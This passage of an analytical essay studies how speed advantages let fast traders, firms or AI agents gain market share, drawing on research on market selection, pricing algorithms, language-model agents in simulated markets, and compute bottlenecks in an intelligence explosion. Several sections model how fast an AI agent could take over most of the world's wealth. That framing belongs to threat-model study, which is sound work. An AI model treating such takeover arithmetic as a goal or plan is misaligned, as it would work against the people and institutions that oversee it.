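The best real-world evidence comes from Taiwan, where the stock exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020. According to research that Aldridge reviews, shares of small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices became more accurate, while the accuracy of large companies' share prices changed little. Faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors lost more in the shares of smaller companies.

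This counts against slow batch auctions more than against the original proposal. Taiwan had shortened the time between its auctions from 25 seconds to 5 by 2014, which is still fifty times as long as the tenth of a second in the original proposal. A trader can wait a tenth of a second without noticing, but news often moves prices within 5 seconds.

European exchanges also run periodic auctions, but alongside continuous markets. The European Union's markets regulator found that 99.9% of orders in these auctions were tied to prices set elsewhere, and about 80% traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. These auctions therefore can't show how well batch trading would set prices if it replaced continuous trading.

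## Do faster firms and investors end up owning the market?

The prize in a race for a stale quote doesn't grow with the winner's wealth, but when an investor bets a share of its wealth and reinvests the gains, each success raises its next stake. This is why economists have long suspected that markets shift wealth towards the investors with the most accurate beliefs, an idea called the market selection hypothesis.

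*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) gives a simple economy as an example. In each period, either A or B happens, and investors can buy one security that pays out if A happens and another that pays out if B happens. All investors save the same share of their wealth and have logarithmic utility, so doubling their wealth is worth as much to them when they are rich as when they are poor. They divide their savings according to their beliefs, so an investor who thinks A has a 60% chance puts 60% on A and 40% on B. This amounts to Kelly betting, a rule that maximizes the long-run growth rate of a bettor's wealth.

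The price of each security is the average of the investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. After each bet, an investor's savings are multiplied by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, divided by the price of that outcome. The price is the same for everyone, so it drops out when we compare two investors:

change in the odds of wealth shares = fast investor's probability for the outcome / slow investor's probability for the outcome

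Suppose A has a true chance of 0.6. The fast investor has had time to work this out, while the slow one believes 0.5. Whenever A happens, the ratio of the fast investor's wealth to the slow one's rises by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Whenever B happens, it falls by a factor of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The average gain in log odds per bet is

0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8) = 0.020

To go from 1% of the wealth to 90%, the fast investor needs a total gain of 6.79, as in the share equation for growing agents. That takes about 340 bets, or about 16 months at one bet per trading day and about seven weeks at ten bets a day.

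Because of luck, the fast investor still has roughly a one-in-four chance of owning less than half the wealth after 340 bets.

The ratio of the fast investor's wealth to the slow investor's grows at a steady average rate, at first because the fast investor gains and later because the slow investor loses. At the start, the price of A is 0.501, close to the slow investor's belief, and the fast investor's wealth grows by about 2% per bet. Once the fast investor owns 90% of the wealth, the price is 0.59 and the fast investor's wealth barely grows, but the slow investor loses about 2% per bet.

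*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) shows that wealth shares in such a market change exactly as probabilities do under Bayes' law, the standard rule for updating beliefs. In the example, prices behave like the forecasts of an observer who starts 99% sure the slow investor is right and learns from each result.

### More bets or better beliefs

An investor can use speed to bet more often, if others will take the other side, or to form more accurate beliefs. The value of better beliefs depends on how wrong the slow investor is. In this table, the fast investor always knows that the true chance is 0.6.

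| Slow investor's belief | Average gain in log odds per bet | Bets needed to go from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 35 |
| 0.4 | 0.081 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 340 |
| 0.55 | 0.0051 | 1,300 |
| 0.59 | 0.00021 | 33,000 |

When an investor's error is small, halving it makes the takeover last about four times as long, so a slightly wrong investor can keep its wealth for a very long time.

A slow investor who learns is even harder to displace. If it estimates the chance of A from the results so far, its estimate after n bets is typically wrong by about 0.49/√n, and it loses an average of 1/(2n) in log odds on the next bet. These losses add up to only about half the logarithm of the number of bets, so the fast investor, who knew the chance of A from the start, would need more than a million bets to go from 1% to 90%.

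In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley prove a general version of this result. Other things being equal, markets favour investors who learn by Bayes' law, and among these, the ones with fewer unknowns to estimate. But the example shows how slow the takeover can be. Learning a permanent fact sooner than others brings little lasting advantage. A fast investor can take over quickly only if the world keeps changing, so that the slow investor's estimates keep going out of date.

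### Where market selection fails

Different saving rates can reverse the result. Blume and Easley combine saving and accuracy in a survival index:

survival index = ln(share of wealth saved per period) − average error of beliefs

The error is measured in log odds per bet, as in the table. An investor with a lower index than someone else eventually loses almost everything. Suppose there is one bet a year, and the fast investor spends 5% of its wealth annually while the slow one spends 2%. Saving more gains the slow investor 0.031 a year, which exceeds the 0.020 it loses through its mistaken belief. The slow investor therefore takes over, and the price of A settles at the wrong value of 0.5. If fast computers are expensive to run, their cost has the same effect as extra spending.

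Saving matters less when bets are more frequent. With one bet per trading day, the fast investor gains about 5 in log odds a year from its accuracy, so a few percentage points of extra spending hardly matter.

The theory also assumes complete markets, in which investors can bet on every outcome that affects them. Real markets are incomplete. For example, few people can buy a security that pays out if their own employer abandons a project. Investors can't lose money on a mistaken belief if nobody sells a security that depends on it. Blume and Easley show that in incomplete markets, investors' attitudes to risk can affect who survives, and the most accurate investor may not win. The economist Coury finds that a range of beliefs, including some wrong ones, survives in such markets however patient the investors are.

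A slow investor can also protect itself by accepting the market's judgement. Under Kelly betting, an investor who thinks an outcome is more likely than its price implies stakes this fraction of its wealth:

stake = (belief − price) / (1 − price)

At the start of the example, the fast investor stakes about 20% of its wealth. If the slow investor adopts the market price as its own belief, it stakes nothing, and the fast investor has nobody to win from. People who hold an index fund, which buys a little of every company, similarly don't bet on their own opinions, though they still pay the spread when they buy or sell.

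Learning from prices can also make the market more accurate. Suppose the true chance of A is 0.6, and two equally rich investors believe it is 0.5 and 0.7. Their errors cancel, so the price is correct at 0.6. But the first belief is slightly more accurate by the measure that matters for survival, so its holder eventually takes over and the price falls to 0.5. Massari points out in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* that selection destroys the benefit of balancing opposite errors. He gives conditions under which the market can preserve this benefit if some investors adjust their beliefs towards the consensus.

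### How large can a fast strategy grow?

An investor with a profitable strategy eventually becomes too large for it. *Market force, ecology, and evolution* (Farmer, 2000) models this by assuming that buying raises the price and selling lowers it, in proportion to the size of the order. Suppose a share's price rises by 1% every Monday, and each £1 million traded moves it by 0.1%. A trader who discovers this pattern buys before the rise and sells afterwards, but the sale lowers the price and reduces the gain.

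| Amount traded | Return per trade | Profit per trade |
|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 0.9% | £9,000 |
| £2 million | 0.8% | £16,000 |
| £5 million | 0.5% | £25,000 |
| £10 million | 0% | £0 |

Farmer compares strategies to species and uses "carrying capacity" for the amount of capital that earns a strategy the most profit, which is £5 million here. Investing that much removes only half the pattern, but a trader who keeps reinvesting profits eventually removes the rest and earns nothing. Farmer, who had worked as a trader, says even the best traders find the right amount hard to estimate and can easily be wrong by a factor of two, and in this model investing twice the right amount reduces the profit to zero.

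Competition uses up a strategy's profit faster. If nine traders find the same pattern and each maximizes its own profit, each invests £1 million and earns £1,000. Together they make £9,000, while a single trader would have made £25,000. They would all earn more if they all invested less, but then each could gain by investing a little more than its share.

In the betting example, the fast investor also moves the price against itself, but it still takes over because the slow investor keeps losing money to it. A trader can make only a limited amount each time a pattern in prices appears, so once it reaches the carrying capacity of one strategy, it can grow further only by finding others. Speed may help it search for them, but a trader ten times as fast can't put ten times as much money into the same pattern.

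Farmer estimates that markets take years to decades to remove a profitable pattern. Part of the delay comes from testing. A good strategy has an expected annual return about equal to the standard deviation of its annual returns, and telling it apart from luck with reasonable confidence takes about four years of results. Accumulating capital also takes time. A fund that earns 25% a year and reinvests everything needs about 30 years to grow from a million dollars to a billion. If it also attracts outside money and doubles every year, it needs ten.

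Fast trading can greatly shorten the tests. If a trader makes 100 times as many independent bets a year, each as good as before, the ratio of return to risk is ten times as high, and a four-year test takes about two weeks. Farmer's estimate therefore fits slow investment funds better than high-frequency traders, though both face limits on how much they can invest. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (2020), which Farmer co-wrote, also finds that a simple market with three strategies moves towards efficiency very slowly.

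### When the slower firm gains too

Fast traders profit largely at the expense of slower ones. Among shops, a difference in speed can benefit both sides. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, model two firms that sell similar products but can change their prices at different intervals. In their example, neither firm has any costs, and each sells

units sold = 1 − own price + rival's price

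If both firms set prices at the same time, each charges 1, sells one unit and earns 1. Neither can gain by changing its price alone.

Now suppose one firm can respond to the other's price immediately. The fast firm's best response is a price halfway between 1 and the slow firm's price. The slow firm knows that if it cuts its price, the fast firm will cut its own and win back many of the customers, so it has less reason to cut. The slow firm does best to charge 1.5, and the fast firm undercuts it at 1.25.

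| Fast firm's updates | Prices (slow, fast) | Units sold (slow, fast) | Profits (slow, fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As often as the slow firm's | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Twice as often | 1.2, 1.1 | 0.9, 1.1 | 1.08, 1.21 |
| Immediate | 1.5, 1.25 | 0.75, 1.25 | 1.125, 1.56 |

The slow firm loses customers but earns up to 12.5% more than when both were slow. Customers pay for both firms' gains through higher prices. Even with an unlimited speed advantage, the fast firm makes only 62.5% of sales and 58% of profits, well short of a 90% share.

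The slow firm also has no reason to catch up. If it updated its prices as often as its rival, competition would push both prices back to 1, and the slow firm would earn less. Brown and MacKay calculate that when both firms update twice per period, one of them would give up as much as 8% of its profit to become slower. In the race to trade on stale quotes, by contrast, a firm that falls behind loses the profit it would have made from those trades.

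Brown and MacKay also collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large American online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday. In the three days after one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fastest made 13% and 34% more price changes to the same product than usual. This suggests their software was responding to the slower retailer.

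For identical products, the second-fastest retailer charged 7% more than the fastest. The retailer that set prices daily charged 10% more than the fastest, and the two that set prices weekly charged 28% and 33% more. This order matches the model's prediction, but other differences between the retailers could also explain it. Brown and MacKay found little sign that shipping costs were responsible.

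To estimate the effect of speed, they fitted a larger version of the model to these data and compared it with a market in which all five retailers set prices simultaneously. They estimated that the differences in speed raised average prices by 5% and total profits by 10%. All five retailers gained, with the fastest earning 22% more and the two slowest about 4% more. The fastest retailer's share of sales rose only from 28% to 31%.

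These estimates depend on rough data, since Brown and MacKay had to infer market shares from Google searches. Even in the simulated market without speed differences, the two weekly retailers charged 32% and 36% more than the fastest retailer, which suggests that speed does not explain their high prices. Their customers were apparently less likely to shop elsewhere.

A fast firm might gain more if it could also commit to a pricing rule for a long time. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), Brown and MacKay model a firm whose algorithm rewards or punishes its rival's prices. The firm can force prices up on its own, even if the rival thinks only about immediate profit, and can earn more than it would if the two firms openly colluded. Customers may be worse off than under full collusion. Simulated rivals that learned by experience soon charged the prices the algorithm was designed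 to produce.

### First offers among language models

Speed can matter much more if buyers don't wait to compare offers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with language models representing both. Each customer wanted either Mexican food or building work, and asked for one to three items and one or two extra features, such as outdoor seating. The customers' agents could search for businesses, ask questions, receive proposals and pay.

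Bansal and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and smaller open models. In a test of how the order of proposals affected customers' choices, the agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that responded first.

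The first proposal's advantage varied between models. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first proposal in some conditions. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 favored the first proposal least, choosing it 60% of the time and the third 13%, an advantage of only 4.5 to one and well below the range in the headline result. The fastest business's share of sales would pass the 90% threshold with some models but not others.

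The order of search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses almost equally often, regardless of its position in the list. A small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the last one listed 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

Accepting the first suitable offer is reasonable if the offers are similar or a delay would be harmful, so these choices alone don't show that customers lost out. But another experiment by Bansal and colleagues suggests that they sometimes did. When the agents received 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 using minimal reasoning, and 65% with Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. The researchers suspect that the agents too readily accepted early proposals from unsuitable businesses.

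Newer models also react strongly to first offers, though in a different way. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, had GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro trade in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post prices. Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all running the same model. Every agent had a private limit, the highest price it could pay or the lowest it could accept.

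With GPT-5.4, agents on the side that moved first opened at widely varying prices, while almost every agent on the other side opened at exactly its own limit. For example, a buyer that could pay up to $1.50 would start by bidding $1.50, which left it no profit if a seller accepted. With GPT-5.4 mini, the pattern reversed in some markets, with the side that moved first offering its limit and the other side trying to make a profit.

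The simulation chose at random who acted first, so the advantage came from the order of moves and not from faster processing. A faster agent could gain this advantage by always making the opening offer, but with GPT-5.4 mini, going first might sometimes hurt it. These results also cover only opening offers. As trading continued, GPT-5.4 agents usually improved their prices by one cent at a time and waited for the gap between buyers and sellers to close. They completed only two to four trades per round on average, when six would have been best. A seller that could count on a quick sale in Bansal and colleagues' market might therefore find no buyer here before the round ended.

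## How far do slower partners and inputs hold a fast agent back?

In most of the models so far, a faster agent speeds up everything it does, but its suppliers, customers, machines and experiments may not speed up with it. Suppose an engineering firm takes ten days to produce a new part, nine to design it and one for an outside workshop to cut it. If the firm learns to design 100 times as fast, the nine days shrink to about two hours, but the workshop still needs its day. The job now takes 1.09 days, so the firm is only 9.2 times as fast overall.

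The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about programs that run on several processors. If an agent does a fraction f of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If the agent can speed up work that originally took 90% of a job's time (f = 0.9), no speed ratio can make the whole job more than ten times as fast. An agent that does its part nine times as fast (s = 9) gets halfway to that limit. At s = 100, the slow step takes up 92% of the time the job still takes.

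In the earlier takeover example, an agent with s = 100 went from 1% of the world's wealth to 90% in 2.3 years. If a tenth of the work behind its growth stays at the old pace, its effective speed ratio is 9.2 and the takeover takes about 28 years. Unlimited speed on the other nine tenths would only reduce this to 25 years. Speeding up more of the slow work helps far more. If only a hundredth of the work stays at the old pace (f = 0.99), the takeover takes 4.6 years with s still at 100.

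### When one input can replace another

Amdahl's law fixes how much slow work each job needs. A firm may be able to change that, for example by using its cheap design time to run simulations, so that it sends fewer test pieces to the workshop. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the other. The standard formula with a constant elasticity is

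output = (f × fast^ρ + (1 − f) × slow^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here "fast" and "slow" are the amounts of the two inputs, both starting at 1, and f is the weight of the fast one. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. If the fast input rises to s while the slow one stays at 1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law.

When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, the inputs are complements and the slow one limits output. With equal weights, output can rise to at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its starting level, which is 2 times at σ = 0.5 and 16 times at σ = 0.8. When σ is 1 or above, there is no limit.

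| Elasticity | Gain from 100 times as much of the fast input | Largest possible gain | Time from 1% to 90% with s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 231 years |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 | 52 years |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 | 35 years |
| 1 | 10 | no limit | 25 years |
| 2 | 30 | no limit | 7.7 years |

The ceiling can be a poor guide to how much a speedup helps an agent that is still far below it. When the elasticity of substitution rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the ceiling rises 32-fold, but the gain from a hundredfold speedup rises by only 40%.

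These takeover times assume that the agent keeps the whole gain, but it may not. In a competitive market, each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output. In the engineering example, speeding up the designers would raise total output to 9.2 times its earlier level but cut their share of income from 90% to 8%. They would earn about 16% less than before, and the workshop would earn 84 times as much. A fast agent that wants a larger share of wealth therefore has to own the slow input, find a replacement for it, or limit how much fast work it sells.

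### Weak links

A partner can also hold a fast agent back by making mistakes. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) credits Michael Kremer with the first formal model of this, published in 1993. Kremer called it the O-ring model, after the faulty gasket that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

In this model, the chances of success at each task multiply. If a product needs ten tasks and each succeeds 95% of the time, about 60% of the products work. A fast agent that does nine of the tasks perfectly raises this to 95%. But if the worker on the tenth task succeeds only half the time, at least half the products fail, however well the other nine tasks are done. Adding more good workers to those nine tasks doesn't help.

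Because success rates multiply, capable agents also have a reason to work with each other. Suppose a product needs two tasks, and two workers succeed at their task 90% of the time while two others succeed 50% of the time. If each pair makes one attempt, two mixed pairs produce 0.9 working products on average, while pairs of equals produce 1.06.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the weak-links idea to the whole American economy. They divide production into tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1 between them, so total output stays finite even if the output of most tasks is infinite. But within each task, machines can replace people completely. Across the industries they studied, machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

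If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 and had only used better machines for the tasks already automated, 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. In terms of Amdahl's law, most of the gain came from raising f, the share of the work that is sped up.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite in the model, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. These numbers are preliminary, and they depend on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms had automated in each year, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement".

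Computers are a precedent for a fast agent held back by slower partners. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. Jones adds that weak links may delay benefits but bring dangers sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link.

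Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links largely explain why economists expect much less growth from AI than AI researchers do. Much of the remaining dispute is about timing. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

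### Would a company with slower researchers be much worse?

AI research is the case where slow inputs matter most for an intelligence explosion. It needs people or AI systems to think, and computing power to run experiments. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland examine this case by imagining three companies, each with a total of 10 million chip-years of computing power.

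| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median of a leading AI company | typical mix of a leading AI company | like the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, including a factor of three for working around the clock. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If the step down from NormalCorp to SlowCorp slows progress by a factor of ten, the similar step up to AutomatedCorp should speed it up by at least as much. Greenblatt's best guess for that speedup is a factor of 20.

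The argument depends on the two steps being roughly symmetrical, but they aren't when inputs are complementary. SlowCorp has 1/250 as much researcher time as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much. If we ignore differences in quality and give researchers and computing power equal weights, the constant-elasticity formula implies the following.

| Elasticity | SlowCorp's progress relative to NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp's progress relative to NormalCorp |
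|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/125 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 1/38 | 9 times |
| 1 | 1/16 | 50 times |

Slow researchers could cripple a company even if very fast ones would barely help it. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this possibility to growing wheat, where losing most of the water ruins the harvest but 100 times as much water hardly improves it. They doubt that it matters much for AI research. The computing power available to the field grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years to 2025, so it would be surprising if today's mix of computing power and thinking happened to be the one at which more thinking stops helping. They also note that aliens who worked 50 times slower than humans could use the same reasoning to dismiss the benefits of working at human speed.

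They concede that a week is probably unfairly short for people, who need time to settle into a project. Their comparison is most useful as a check on intuitions and can't replace a measurement of the elasticity.

### Is computing power for experiments the bottleneck?

The research group Epoch AI argued that computing power would soon limit progress from better software alone, based on an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replied that, if research labour and computing power are weighted equally, this figure would limit AI software progress to about six times its present pace, even with an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers. Estimates from other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the limit between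 2 and 100 times the present pace.

Forethought finds the lower limits implausible because abundant researchers could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the failures early. Factories have few comparable options. Economic studies also cover labour-to-capital ratios that vary by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by many thousands. These studies compare more workers with fewer, so they reveal little about the effect of smarter or faster workers. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that raising every researcher to the level of the best would speed up progress sixfold.

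Forethought guesses that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1, which implies a maximum speedup of 32 times or more, and concludes that limited computing power would hardly slow the early stages. This seems a little too optimistic, because by the same formula a thousandfold increase in thinking speeds up research 32 times at an elasticity of 1 but only ten times at 0.83. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance of a very large software explosion, meaning a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute in under a year without new hardware.

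A few months later, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI companies directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and examined how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make computing power and researchers easy substitutes.

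They then repeated the analysis, assuming that research needs experiments nearly as large as the leading models. Computing has become cheaper, but leading models have grown so quickly that each such experiment costs more than before. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

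The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing over time, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. That amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The one-third figure is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

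Even the higher estimate is less secure than it looks, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. They describe the two results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, where a ceiling exists. It is also within the range that Forethought guessed.

The main disagreement is over whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Forethought points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has fallen for a decade, yet algorithms have kept improving. In the discussion of *Slow corporations*, a commenter replies that access to larger machines may have made those improvements possible. The commenter doubts that researchers could have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting on something as weak as GPT-2, a language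 model from 2019. Greenblatt answers that AI researchers could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near its size. He estimates that a thousandfold smaller training run would set them back a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which very fast researchers might soon recover.

Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that supports the commenter's view. Improvements in algorithms made initial training about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times as efficient for the largest. But developers may have found methods that suit large models because those were the models they were trying to build.

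Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and suggest better tests. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. Using AI labour instead of people would make this experiment cheaper. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

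### Seven possible limits

People were debating what would slow an intelligence explosion before there was data on the question. In a 2011 mailing-list post, Sandberg asked which of seven factors would limit it most, and Loosemore and Goertzel responded to each factor in turn.

| Possible limit | Loosemore and Goertzel's reply |
|---|---|
| Economic growth rate | The arrival of human-level AI would itself transform the economy |
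| Availability of investment | Companies and governments would compete to pay for it |
| Gathering information by experiment | More intelligence would find faster experiments |
| Complexity of software | AI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware |
| Shortage of hardware | This would slow only the beginning |
| Bandwidth | Research splits into parts that need little communication |
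| Delays from the speed of light | Brain signals are so slow that electronics have ample room to improve |

So far, the evidence has largely supported the reply about investment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. But such growth can't continue for long if it requires spending to grow as fast. Spending that started at 1% of an economy's output and tripled every year would exceed total output in just over four years. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

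Replacing slow software with faster hardware shifts the delay to designing and manufacturing that hardware. The chip shortage may also continue past the early stage, because AI systems that do research need the same chips as their experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Dividing research among more workers helps only up to a point. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that a 50-fold increase in a staff of 4,000 is worth only about a threefold increase in work done in sequence. The reply about the speed of light is stronger, at least for machines in one building. Even a message's round trip between London and New York feels like only 50 seconds to an agent with s = 1,000.

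Experiments are the most serious of the seven. Loosemore and Goertzel observe that laboratories complain about the cost of scientists, not the slowness of nature. They think it would be a strange coincidence if research had reached the limits of both at once. But we should expect a laboratory to be short of both scientists and the other things it can buy. A sensible manager who is short of equipment moves money from scientists to equipment until another pound spent on either is worth the same. Their argument works better for delays that money can't shorten, since nothing keeps those in balance with the supply of scientists.

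Loosemore and Goertzel define an explosion as a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in intelligence, and suggest that the upper figure might bring a thousand years of science in one year. By Amdahl's law, research can go 1,000 times as fast only if less than a thousandth of the original work stays at its old pace. If 1% does, scientists who think 1,000 times as fast make discoveries only 91 times as fast. Loosemore and Goertzel's suggestion assumes that the speed of physical experiments doesn't become a significant factor, which is the limit they were trying to rule out.

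### When every test takes a fixed time

A model from November 2026 examines experiments alone. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, imagines an agent that makes discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. Thinking takes no time, while every test takes the same time for everyone. Intelligence only affects which hypothesis the agent tests next. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, then

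chance that a test succeeds = β + (1 − β) × r

Suppose 5% of hypotheses are productive. An ordinary agent with β = 0.1 succeeds in 14.5% of its tests and a superintelligent agent with β = 0.9 succeeds in 90.5%, so the superintelligent agent makes discoveries about six times as fast. If half the hypotheses are productive, it is only 1.7 times as fast, because guessing also works well. As productive hypotheses become rarer, its speed advantage approaches but never exceeds a factor of nine, the ratio of the two β values.

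Luuk simulated six situations 100 times each. In every situation, some discoveries had to come before others. The table gives the average time to complete every available discovery, in units of one digital test.

| Situation | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, few useless hypotheses | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Digital tests | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
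| Digital tests, some needing slow approval | 146 | 52 | 2.8 |
| Physical tests, each 100 times as long | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |

Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed about nine tests in a row, which would take about four and a half years at six months per test. Waiting for slow partners' approval held back the fast agent more than the slow one. It made the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long but the ordinary agent only 1.6 times as long, because the ordinary agent was already spending most of its time on useless tests.

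The ninefold cap is less informative than the floor because it depends on setting β to 0.1 for an ordinary agent, and nobody knows what β a human scientist would have. Against an agent with β = 0.0009, which guesses almost every time, the cap is 1,000-fold, and the superintelligent agent was 77 times as fast in the digital case.

The floor depends on what Luuk calls the model's strongest assumption, that no amount of intelligence can shorten a test. In the model, each test also gives only a yes or a no, whereas a well-designed experiment can inform many hypotheses at once. Luuk replies that a new experimental method needs testing too, but accepts that it could make all later tests much faster and that the simulation leaves this out. The simulation also leaves out discoveries made by reasoning alone. Luuk agrees that progress could be fast where experiments run on computers.

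### Finding a way around the slow step

All these limits apply to a given way of doing the work, and a fast agent has plenty of time to look for another way. Farmers once threshed grain by hand, which nobody could do 100 times as fast, but the combine harvester removed the need for it. Going by Jones and Tonetti's 87% figure, such changes seem to account for most of the productivity growth since 1950.

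The economist Charles Jones has suggested that inputs seem easier to substitute in the long run because firms adapt their methods. A firm with a sudden abundance of labour can't use it well at first, because its methods suit the old mix of inputs. Once it invents methods that suit the new mix, the elasticity of substitution rises towards 1. Forethought argues that fast AI researchers could reorganize their own work in days or weeks instead of years. It adds that they would need only one good route around the shortage of computing power, such as smaller experiments, better-designed ones or a different source of training data.

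*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a model of AI research whose tasks are complements. Better technology gets more AI research out of each chip, which resembles a higher s, and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, which raises f. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it can't show whether that computing power would become the next bottleneck.

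How long an agent takes to redesign its work can matter more than its speed ratio. The earlier agent with s = 100 needs 28 years to take over because a tenth of its work stays slow. If it spends two years finding a process in which only a hundredth stays slow, it takes over after 6.3 years in total. If the search takes ten years, the total is 13. Raising the speed ratio from 100 to 1,000 while a tenth of the work stays slow only reduces the time to 25 years.

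Some slow steps are hard to eliminate, particularly when someone else controls them. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years unless regulators accept other evidence, and they decide that at their own pace.

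## Can one project outgrow the world it trades with and learns from?

A fast project that has to wait for slow outsiders could do more of the work itself, but it would then lose much of what it gains from trade and from other people's discoveries. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could improve itself quickly enough to overtake everyone else. "Foom" is slang for an AI system rapidly improving its own abilities.

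Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It chooses a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements secret, and uses each generation to build the next. It stops only when its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

The closest real example Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help their makers build better ones. In 1968, his team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never became radically productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks it fell short because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large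 community of people who build and use them.

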